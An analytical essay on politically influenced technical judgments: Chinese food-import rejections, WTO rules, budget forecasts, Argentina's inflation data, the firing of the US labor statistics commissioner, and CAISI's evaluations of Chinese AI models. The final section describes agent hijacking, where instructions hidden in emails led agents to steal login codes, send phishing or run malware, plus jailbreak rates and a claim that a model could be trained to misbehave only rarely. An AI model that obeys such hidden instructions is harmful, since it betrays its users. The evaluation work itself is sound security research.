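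Their two case studies show how this works. In 2012, during a naval standoff with the Philippines, Chinese inspectors began opening every container of Philippine bananas and rejecting a whole container if they found one insect. Growers pressed their own government to settle the dispute. But China had rejected a small shipment a few weeks before the standoff, so a Philippine official could say the rejections were unconnected to it. In March and April 2017, after South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system, Chinese refusals of Korean food were 280% higher than a year earlier. Most were for faulty labels or packaging, and China had not changed its written rules.

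### Norwegian salmon after the Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. The committee is independent of the Norwegian government, but Beijing blamed Norway and froze political contacts. Chinese officials then subjected Norwegian salmon to longer veterinary checks. Fresh salmon spoils quickly, so a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal. Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from more than 90% in 2010 to about 30% in 2013. China opened its market to fresh Scottish salmon in January 2011.

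Norwegian exporters lost less than these figures suggest, because their sales to Vietnam rose sharply and traders moved much of that fish across the border into China. Xianwen Chen and Roberto Garcia, who studied the trade in 2016, described this as a way around the sanctions. In 2020 the economist Ivar Kolstad compared Norway with a weighted combination of similar countries that had not quarrelled with China. He estimated that the dispute had cost Norway between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports of all goods from 2011 to 2013. His estimate excludes goods that reached China through a third country, so it is compatible with Chen and Garcia's account.

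China later cited a real fish virus as a reason for some restrictions, but that does not explain why the checks tightened just after the prize. The two governments restored relations in December 2016, when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests, and the salmon trade reopened the next year. Beijing never announced a sanction, but the timing of both the tightening and the reopening makes politics the most likely cause.

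### Japanese seafood

China banned Japanese seafood openly and gave safety as its reason. The ban covered all Japanese seafood and began on 24 August 2023, the day the operator of the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant started releasing treated cooling water into the Pacific. China had been the largest market for Japan's seafood, buying more than a fifth of its seafood exports in 2022.

In July 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Japan's planned release of treated water from Fukushima met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Japan pointed out that several Chinese nuclear plants discharged more tritium, the main radioactive substance left in the water, than Fukushima would. China replied that water that had touched melted fuel differed from a working plant's discharge. But Chinese boats kept fishing in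 the north-west Pacific, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of contaminated seas. Kim and colleagues note that some observers linked China's ban on Japanese seafood to Japan's growing military cooperation with the United States and South Korea.

After Japan agreed to let Chinese experts take samples, Beijing eased the ban in June 2025. It allowed seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures if exporters provided radiation certificates, and the first scallops left in early November. About two weeks later, days after advising against travel to Japan, Beijing stopped the trade again. Chinese officials said Japan had not supplied the technical documents it had promised. A foreign ministry spokeswoman also said there would be no market for the seafood anyway after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Beijing published no new radiation finding to explain the change, and the trade had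 still not resumed in early 2026.

The 2023 ban is hard to classify because a safety dispute and a political one happened at the same time. The second halt in imports is much easier to attribute to politics because the same government had accepted the seafood as safe only weeks before.

### The science requirement in trade law

Such disputes fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which has covered food safety and animal and plant health since 1995. A government may choose how much risk it will accept, and may be stricter than international standards. But it must base its measures on a scientific risk assessment, must not restrict trade more than it needs to, and must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions. When the science is insufficient, it may act provisionally if it looks for better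 evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Another government can challenge a measure before a panel, which may consult independent scientists. Outsiders who have a strong interest in finding errors therefore have a right to examine the assessment. In 1998, for example, the EU lost a case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

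Japan's case against South Korea showed how much freedom governments still have under these rules. In 2013 Korea banned all fish from eight Japanese prefectures, including Fukushima, and required extra radiation tests on other Japanese food. A panel ruled in 2018 that Korea had discriminated against Japan, because Japanese food contained as little radioactive caesium as food from elsewhere. It also found a simple caesium limit would have protected Koreans well enough.

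In April 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned both findings. It held that the panel had focused too narrowly on radiation measured in the food and neglected conditions in Japan that could contaminate food in future. The panel had also tested Japan's alternative mainly against one of Korea's three aims, keeping people's yearly dose under a numerical limit. The other two, keeping radiation in food at ordinary levels and keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, are harder to measure, so a government that states its goal vaguely is harder to prove wrong.

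Korea kept its ban, but the ruling did not establish that the ban was scientifically justified. Japan had not argued that Korea lacked a proper risk assessment, and the Appellate Body had no power to send the case back for a new hearing.

The agreement is even weaker when officials change enforcement without changing the rules. As Grundke and Moser point out on the economics site VoxEU, governments must notify the WTO of new rules that significantly affect trade, but not of stricter inspections. South Korea complained to the WTO about China's treatment of its companies in March 2017 but decided that September not to bring a case. It said it needed Beijing's cooperation, and it had no official document ordering the restrictions. Lia Nogueira, who worked on the European seafood study, said in AAEA's *Something Fishy in Seafood Trade?* that the rules are "not strong enough" to prevent deliberate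 misuse.

Governments that do bring a case may wait years for a final ruling, and Japan's complaint against Korea took almost four years. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so in many disputes a losing government can appeal and leave the case undecided. China and Japan have joined a substitute appeal system, so Japan could get a final ruling on the seafood ban if it brought a case.

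## Budget forecasts and official statistics: what independence has measurably changed

Finance ministries leave a better record for outsiders to check than food inspectors do, because a budget forecast gives an amount for a specific year and anyone can later compare it with the result. Ministers control these forecasts in some countries, while independent experts have a role in them in others, so economists can try to measure what independence changes.

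### How optimistic governments are

A government's budget balance is its income minus its spending. Economists usually state it as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Ministers have a reason to forecast a better balance than they expect, because they can put off raising taxes or cutting services if the forecast shows the deficit shrinking by itself.

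Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments forecast a budget balance that was too good by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. A government that expected a deficit of 1% of GDP in three years' time would therefore typically run one of 2.5%. American and British three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. This was roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments were, on average, forecasting that the deficit would disappear within three years.

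Much of the error came from forecasts of economic growth, which were too high by 1.8 percentage points three years ahead. Each point of shortfall in growth worsened the budget balance by about half a point, so optimism about growth accounts for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error. Some of the rest may have innocent causes, since parliaments often spend more than budgeted and some finance ministries may publish ambitious targets to encourage discipline.

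The average bias does not prove a political motive. Honest forecasters can also overestimate how long a boom will last, and the bias was larger in booms. An unforeseen recession makes every government's forecasts look optimistic, and many of the European records covered only 2001 to 2009, a period that ended in a severe recession. Political incentives can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because ministers had promised a balanced budget and wanted to be sure of keeping that promise.

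Eurozone deficit forecasts give better evidence about motive. Members of the euro promise to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and a government that breaks the limit risks a public reprimand and, in theory, a fine. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the 2008 financial crisis only one forecast by a euro government put the deficit two years ahead above 3%. Actual deficits did not drop off in the same way at 3%. Between 1999 and 2007, euro countries broke the limit more often than other European countries but forecast breaking it less often.

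Governments already over the limit were the most optimistic. Being over the limit raised optimism about the following year by about 1.7% of GDP more for euro governments than for governments outside the euro, and by over 2% more for forecasts two years ahead. These estimates control for shocks that hit all the countries in the same year. Ordinary forecasting mistakes would not cluster around a legal threshold, so this pattern is hard to explain without politics.

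### Chile's expert panels

Chile depends heavily on copper, whose price swings widely, and its finance ministry could easily persuade itself to spend a temporary windfall. In 2000 the government adopted a rule, made law in 2006, that sets a budget target for normal conditions. The government may run a larger deficit than the target only if the economy is below its long-run trend or the copper price is below its ten-year trend. When either is above trend, the government must save the extra revenue.

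Chile has two panels of outside experts judge what counts as "normal" under its budget rule, because a minister who made that judgement could escape the rule at will. In the middle of each year, one panel estimates how far the economy is from its trend and the other estimates the medium-term price of copper. Elected politicians still decide how to tax and spend. This division is close to the Red Book's distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, except that Chile also moved part of the assessment outside the government.

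The government saved most of the money from rising copper prices between 2003 and 2008, although this made it very unpopular. When the global recession arrived in 2009, it could afford to spend freely, and its approval ratings recovered within a year. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel credits the independent panels as well as the budget rule for this success.

The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Chile's one-year forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. But those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels did not exist for the first 23 of those 33 years, so Chilean forecasters may already have been cautious. An error of 1.4% of GDP is also large, even if pessimism is safer for the public finances than equal optimism.

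Evidence from other Latin American countries also weakens the case that Chile was exceptional. In *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues compared forecasts in budget documents from six countries between 2000 and 2018 with actual outcomes. In most countries, forecasts of the budget balance were not generally optimistic, though some forecasts of its components may have been.

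### Do fiscal councils make forecasts more honest?

Many countries have created a fiscal council, a non-partisan public body that checks the government's budget plans and often makes forecasts of its own. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, counted 39 of them, two-thirds founded after 2007. Examples include Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, and the US Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974.

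Frankel and Schreger estimated that, among euro countries already over the 3% deficit limit, those with an independent body that made its own budget forecasts had official forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. Independent forecasts brought no such reduction outside the euro, where governments had less reason to hide a breach. No EU government was legally required to use the independent forecasts, so if the independent bodies caused the improvement, they did so mainly by publishing a rival forecast that made an implausible official one embarrassing.

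Beetsma and colleagues used newer data from 27 EU countries and found smaller, less certain effects. They looked at the primary balance, which leaves out interest payments on debt.

| Measure | Simple comparison of years with and without a council | Estimate after allowing for country, year and economic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth | Lower by just over 0.1 points | Lower by 0.3 points, not statistically significant |
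| Optimism about the primary balance | Lower by about 0.7% of GDP | Lower by 0.7% of GDP, not statistically significant |
| Size of the error in the primary balance, in either direction | Smaller by about 0.75% of GDP | Smaller by 1.1% of GDP, weakly significant |

The last estimate is the most encouraging, because 1.1% of GDP is about two-thirds of the average error. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that councils seem "to eliminate optimistic biases". The abstract more cautiously describes the forecasts as "possibly less optimistic".

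Councils themselves may also change little, if careful governments are the ones that create them. Frankel and Schreger raised this objection to their own results, since a country that values honest forecasts is more likely both to make them and to set up a body to check them. Beetsma and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each country with itself over time, which rules out a lasting national habit of caution as the cause. But a new government might decide to forecast more carefully and found a council in the same year, and this comparison would not separate the two effects.

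Europe offers a possible way to separate the two explanations, because after 2011 EU rules required many governments to create or designate independent bodies. If these imposed councils improved forecasts as much as the ones governments chose to create, the carefulness of the governments could not fully explain the improvement. Beetsma and colleagues tried this comparison but had too few countries to get a reliable answer.

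Other evidence suggests that independence does matter. Frankel cites research from 2000 by John Frendreis and Raymond Tatalovich, who found that the White House budget office predicted American growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve did. All three forecast the same economy, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap.

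Councils also had a somewhat stronger effect on budget forecasts than on growth forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest this is because banks and international organisations already publish growth forecasts, which makes an unusual official forecast easy to spot. Few outsiders have the information to forecast a government's budget, so a council adds more there.

Politicians can still manipulate an independent body through the inputs it must use. The Congressional Budget Office must assume current law will stay in force. According to Frankel, members of Congress have made the official cost of tax cuts look small by giving them an expiry date, while openly saying they meant to extend them.

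### Argentina's inflation figures

People can eventually compare a budget forecast with the actual result, but nobody can observe a country's inflation rate directly. A statistics office has to calculate it from thousands of prices. If a government takes control of the office, outsiders need their own measurement to prove that the official inflation figure is wrong.

Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office in 2007. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021), a set of slides by the economist Alberto Cavallo, shows that officials tried to identify the shops whose prices the office sampled, and then intervened in the office. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, lost her post early that year. Lower official inflation made the government look competent and reduced its payments on some government bonds, which were linked to the official index.

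Cavallo began publishing alternative indexes the same year on a website called Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"). According to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), he collected daily prices from the websites of two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires and combined them using the methods the statistics office had used before the intervention.

Online supermarket prices leave out rent, transport and most services, so they might rise faster than official inflation even where the official figures are accurate. Cavallo tested this in *Online and official price indexes* (2013) by using the same method in five countries, with prices collected between October 2007 and March 2011 from the largest supermarket in each. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index stayed close to official inflation. In the slides, Argentina's average annual inflation was 20.1% in the online index and 8.5%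 in the official one. At those rates, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 208 pesos four years later by the online index and 139 by the official one.

In 2011 the government tried to suppress other private estimates by fining consulting firms that published their own inflation figures. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing an average of the firms' estimates. Cavallo was working in the United States, where the government could not fine him.

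In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund, which requires its members to report accurate economic data, censured Argentina over its inflation and growth figures. This was its first censure of a country for inaccurate data. The manipulation continued until Argentines elected a new president in 2015, and the Fund lifted the censure in 2016 after the new government had rebuilt the inflation index. Private measurement had exposed the false figures within months, but that did not stop the government from publishing them. Independent estimates offer a similar check on the scores that the US government publishes for Chinese AI models.

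### Rules that protect official statistics

Statistics offices in many democracies follow rules that make this kind of interference harder. They announce release dates well in advance, often a year ahead, so a minister cannot hold back a bad unemployment figure until after an election. They also publish their methods, so outsiders can see a sudden change in how an office calculates a number and ask why.

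Statistical offices also limit who sees the figures early. A minister with a day's notice can prepare a flattering explanation or arrange a distracting announcement, and traders can profit from a leak. In June 2018 President Trump received the monthly jobs figures the evening before their release. About an hour before they came out, he wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to them, and investors correctly guessed that they were good.

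In Britain, ministers and selected officials could see figures from the Office for National Statistics up to 24 hours before the public. John Pullinger, the head of the office, ended this early access from July 2017, after press reports that shortly before a release the pound often moved in the direction the figures would justify. Ministers now normally see the office's figures when the public does. Government departments that produce their own statistics can still show them to ministers early.

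Fixed terms give the officials who produce statistics some protection from political pressure. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the jobs and inflation figures, serves a four-year term that does not end when a new president takes office. But the president can legally remove a commissioner before the term is over, so the protection depends largely on custom.

### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

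On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed that the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

Trump offered no evidence, and the revisions had an ordinary explanation. The bureau surveys employers every month, publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied, and updates it twice as late answers arrive. Career staff do this work, and the commissioner sees the figures only when they are complete.

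The bureau released an unwelcome figure on the scheduled day, and its published methods let economists explain the revisions within hours. These rules protected the report but not Commissioner McEntarfer's job. The leaders of the National Intelligence Council had lost their jobs in a similar way less than three months earlier.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, as successor, but withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. The Senate approval requirement was therefore a further safeguard, though it left the bureau with an acting head for a year.

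Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reported for Reuters that there had been no evidence of data manipulation since McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau had announced job losses in several months and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it made its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. These unfavorable figures are strong evidence against crude falsification, because a president who controlled the data would hardly have chosen them, but they are weaker evidence against small adjustments. Private figures, such as the payroll company ADP's monthly employment estimate, would help to expose a large distortion but not a slight one.

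Damage to the bureau's capacity was more visible than any damage to its honesty. The administration had already disbanded advisory boards of outside experts on data collection before the dismissal. By the beginning of 2026, more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant, and the bureau had reduced the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 prevented staff from collecting household data for October, so the bureau published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history.

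Governments of both parties had underfunded the bureau for years, and the staff losses were part of cuts across the federal government, so the president's anger over one report does not account for all of this. But the result for users is similar whatever the motive. A smaller sample makes an estimate less precise, which leads to larger revisions, and Trump had cited a large revision as proof of rigging.

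Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce each change in advance and publish the research behind it. This is a form of pre-commitment, but it rests on a commissioner's promise. The administration is also moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work influences policy into a category with weaker job protection. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani she feared the category would include statisticians, who do not make policy but produce numbers that affect it.

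A 2026 survey by the polling organisation AP-NORC and the data group USAFacts found that 15% of American adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment, down from 25% in 2024, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Poll* (2026). The dismissal may have contributed, but trust in federal information about health care and abortion also fell by ten points, so the survey cannot isolate its effect.

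The answers also depended heavily on party. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during the two years. AP-NORC (2026) reported that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% over that period, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Many people seem to judge official information partly by who is in power, so trust is a poor guide to whether a safeguard is working.

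## US evaluations of Chinese AI models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI, a US government agency, published four assessments of Chinese models on its own and a fifth with its British counterpart. In each one, it scored the products of America's main technological rival against those of American companies. Unlike most travel warnings, the assessments contain numbers that outsiders can compare with independent estimates, as economists did with Argentina's inflation figures.

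### The instruction from the White House

In a passage on free speech, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to study how closely Chinese frontier models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. A passage on national security told CAISI to search adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and compare those systems with American ones. The plan also told CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only the instruction about Chinese talking points mentions publishing evaluations.

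The plan also gives a good reason to report on American models. It says that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in these models probably show what adversaries will have later.

All five public assessments were about a Chinese model, and American models appeared only for comparison. Under President Biden, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint assessments of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI kept testing American models under its agreements with developers, but most of those results stayed private. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. An assessment of a Chinese model still appeared the following month.

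This imbalance is partly innocent, because CAISI tests American models confidentially and American developers publish their own safety reports. But a reader who relies on CAISI will still learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about the faults of American ones.

### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed well and had cost little to train. On 30 September, CAISI published an assessment comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI staff ran the downloaded DeepSeek models on their own machines instead of using the company's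 online service. The results therefore describe the models and not the company's servers.

Two of the security tests cover agent hijacking and jailbreaking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Jailbreaking means wording a harmful request so that a model answers it despite its training to refuse.

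| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security challenges solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software engineering problems solved | 55% (V3.1) | 63 to 67% (best models) |
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked agent tried to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Chinese state narratives echoed, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |
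| Chinese state narratives echoed, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |

Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models, on average across several kinds of attack. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. CAISI said that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This fairly described the relative difference, but it left out that V3.1 avoided the narratives 95% of the time in English and 88% in Chinese. Most of the difference appeared in Chinese, so it mattered less to the American companies that CAISI was advising.

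Despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's advertised prices were lower, but a model that needs more attempts and uses more text to finish a task can cost more overall. CAISI wrote in the heading for this result that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American models, although the 35% figure came from comparing one model from each country.

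### What politicians made of the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates", that DeepSeek was far behind, and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in its own report. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted CAISI as writing that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task". CAISI also warned that its measurements had known methodological limitations.

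These disclaimers are not strong evidence that the scientists disagreed with Lutnick, because NIST routinely adds similar notices to reports that name commercial products. CAISI's press release also opened with the claim that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, so the simplification didn't start with Lutnick. The claim about adoption was doubtful for open-weight models. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on the model marketplace OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used as a baseline.

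Lutnick's clearest overstatement was that relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which could not show this about a French or Canadian model. Like the Iraq white paper, his statement was broader and more certain than the analysis behind it. But the full DeepSeek report was public from the start, so a journalist could compare it with his statement within days.

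Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. A ban is a reasonable response to a model that attackers can easily hijack, but the same concern would apply to any such model, and CAISI had reported on only one developer's weaknesses.

By November 2026 the political argument had changed. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two House committee chairmen wrote that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and performed nearly as well as frontier models. They also wrote that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers wanted. The chairmen were worried partly by how good the models were, whereas Lutnick had warned Americans against using them partly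 because they were weak. Both could have been right, since the models improved a great deal in the 14 months between the two statements.

The chairmen also argued that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But if bad scores count as evidence of danger while good scores are discounted because they may hide it, no test result can make a Chinese model look safer.

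### Eric Hartford's criticism

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the CAISI report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake in the argument as a developer of open models, including "uncensored" ones without the usual refusals. Some of the essay's criticisms are stronger than others.

Hartford pointed out that CAISI's report contained no evidence of a backdoor, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is an important correction to the alarm that followed, but CAISI did not claim otherwise in its main findings, which concerned models that obey an outside attacker too readily.

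Hartford also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, and downloading the model to run locally, which sends nothing. This difference matters for privacy, but it does not rebut the hijacking result, because CAISI found the weakness in downloaded models. An agent on a company's own computer can still email passwords to a criminal if it follows instructions hidden in a message.

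Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is more convincing. CAISI did not test Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, which are also open-weight models, or older American models that had received less safety training. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the weaknesses come from Chinese development or from spending less on safety. However, Hartford overlooked that CAISI did test OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is an open-weight model.

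That comparison is less flattering to the United States than Lutnick's statement. CAISI later published scores for DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss on the same eight benchmarks. V3.1 did better on the six covering software engineering, science, general knowledge and mathematics, and gpt-oss did better on the two cyber tests. The American model is much smaller, which makes its performance more impressive, and the two scored about the same on an independent index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. American companies led with their closed models, but had no clear lead in open-weight models, the kind DeepSeek releases.

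As Hartford argued, the political test was one-sided by design. The White House had asked only about Chinese talking points, so CAISI measured only those. The 2 to 3% score shows that American models seldom repeat Beijing's claims, but it does not measure whether they slant towards Washington's. CAISI could have tested for this by adding questions on which the American government's account is disputed.

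None of this explains away the security results. Hartford attributed them to a smaller safety budget, which may be right, but an agent that leaks passwords harms the customer whatever the cause. The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to come from small choices about wording or scoring. However, the results do not support claims about every foreign model, or about models that DeepSeek released later.

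### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's second assessment was shorter and calmer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. It judged the model to be the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. CAISI also published results that favoured Kimi, including a score of 93% on a mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5.

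CAISI asked the political questions in four languages this time. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these figures with September's, because it had expanded the set of questions. It also reported that few people were using Kimi. In the month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

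The web page carried no statement from the Commerce Secretary, and neither did CAISI's later pages on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. To reach this figure it combined many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

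odds of success = e^(capability − difficulty)

CAISI used a computer program to find the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. It then put the capabilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. The odds for GPT-5.5 are therefore 3^2.3, or about 12.5 times as high. Suppose V4 Pro has a 30% chance of solving a certain task:

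- V4 Pro's odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
- GPT-5.5's odds are 0.43 × 12.5 = 5.4.
- GPT-5.5's chance is 5.4 ÷ (1 + 5.4) = 84%.

CAISI later said that a 400-point increase on the scale multiplies the odds by ten. This is slightly more than tripling them twice, and would make the chance 86%.

The calculation applies to a single task, not a whole benchmark. On the cyber benchmark, V4 Pro solved 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, well short of 85%. Some tasks are easy for both models and others are too hard for either, so the average moves less than the odds on a medium task. A single number also doesn't distinguish a model that is weaker at everything from one that is weaker at a few things.

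| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
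| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and at least 33 points behind on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Most of the overall gap therefore came from those three. CAISI built the first two itself. CAISI also gave each of the five subject areas equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

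### Private tests and pre-commitment

DeepSeek's own technical report placed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. One reason for the disagreement with CAISI is that DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report and could have left out unfavourable ones. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

Outsiders cannot verify the pre-commitment, because CAISI stated it in a single sentence and gave no dated list. Pre-commitment also cannot correct a set of tests that favours one side from the start. By April 2026, CAISI knew from its earlier assessments that Chinese models tended to do well in mathematics and less well on cyber tasks, so it could have predicted roughly which mix of tests would produce a larger gap.

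Private tests present a similar trade-off. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by collecting them with other internet text, and their models would score well from memory. V4 Pro's results are consistent with this concern. It scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench, which tests similar skills. But secrecy also prevents DeepSeek or anyone else from checking whether PortBench is fair. ARC-AGI-2 partly addresses this problem because an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote the tasks and controls access to them.

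CAISI took other steps that suggest it was not trying to make V4 Pro look bad. Staff used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and repeated one of its published tests to check that they were running the model correctly. They gave every model the same software for agent tasks and the same limit on how much text it could process. They also disclosed that V4 Pro's cyber score was an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

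### A cheaper Chinese model

The cost comparison was narrow, but its result favoured DeepSeek. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the two models' costs on seven of the nine benchmarks, counting only the tasks that both had solved.

V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison excluded GPT-5.5 and other expensive American models. V4 Pro might have looked even cheaper against those models, though they can also do more. A business deciding between a cheap model and a much better one would need to see that comparison too.

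In September 2025, CAISI reported that the best DeepSeek model cost more than a similar American one. Seven months later, while the administration wanted the world to adopt American AI, CAISI reported that a new model cost less than a similar American one. If the agency adjusted its findings to please its political superiors, it would probably have left out the cost comparison.

### GLM-5.2 and the choice of safeguards

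CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (17 July 2026) is the most balanced of the assessments. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, and about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

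GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of the 31 publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded, although attacks tailored to the model by software did better. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help build a cyberattack when the request had no obvious criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

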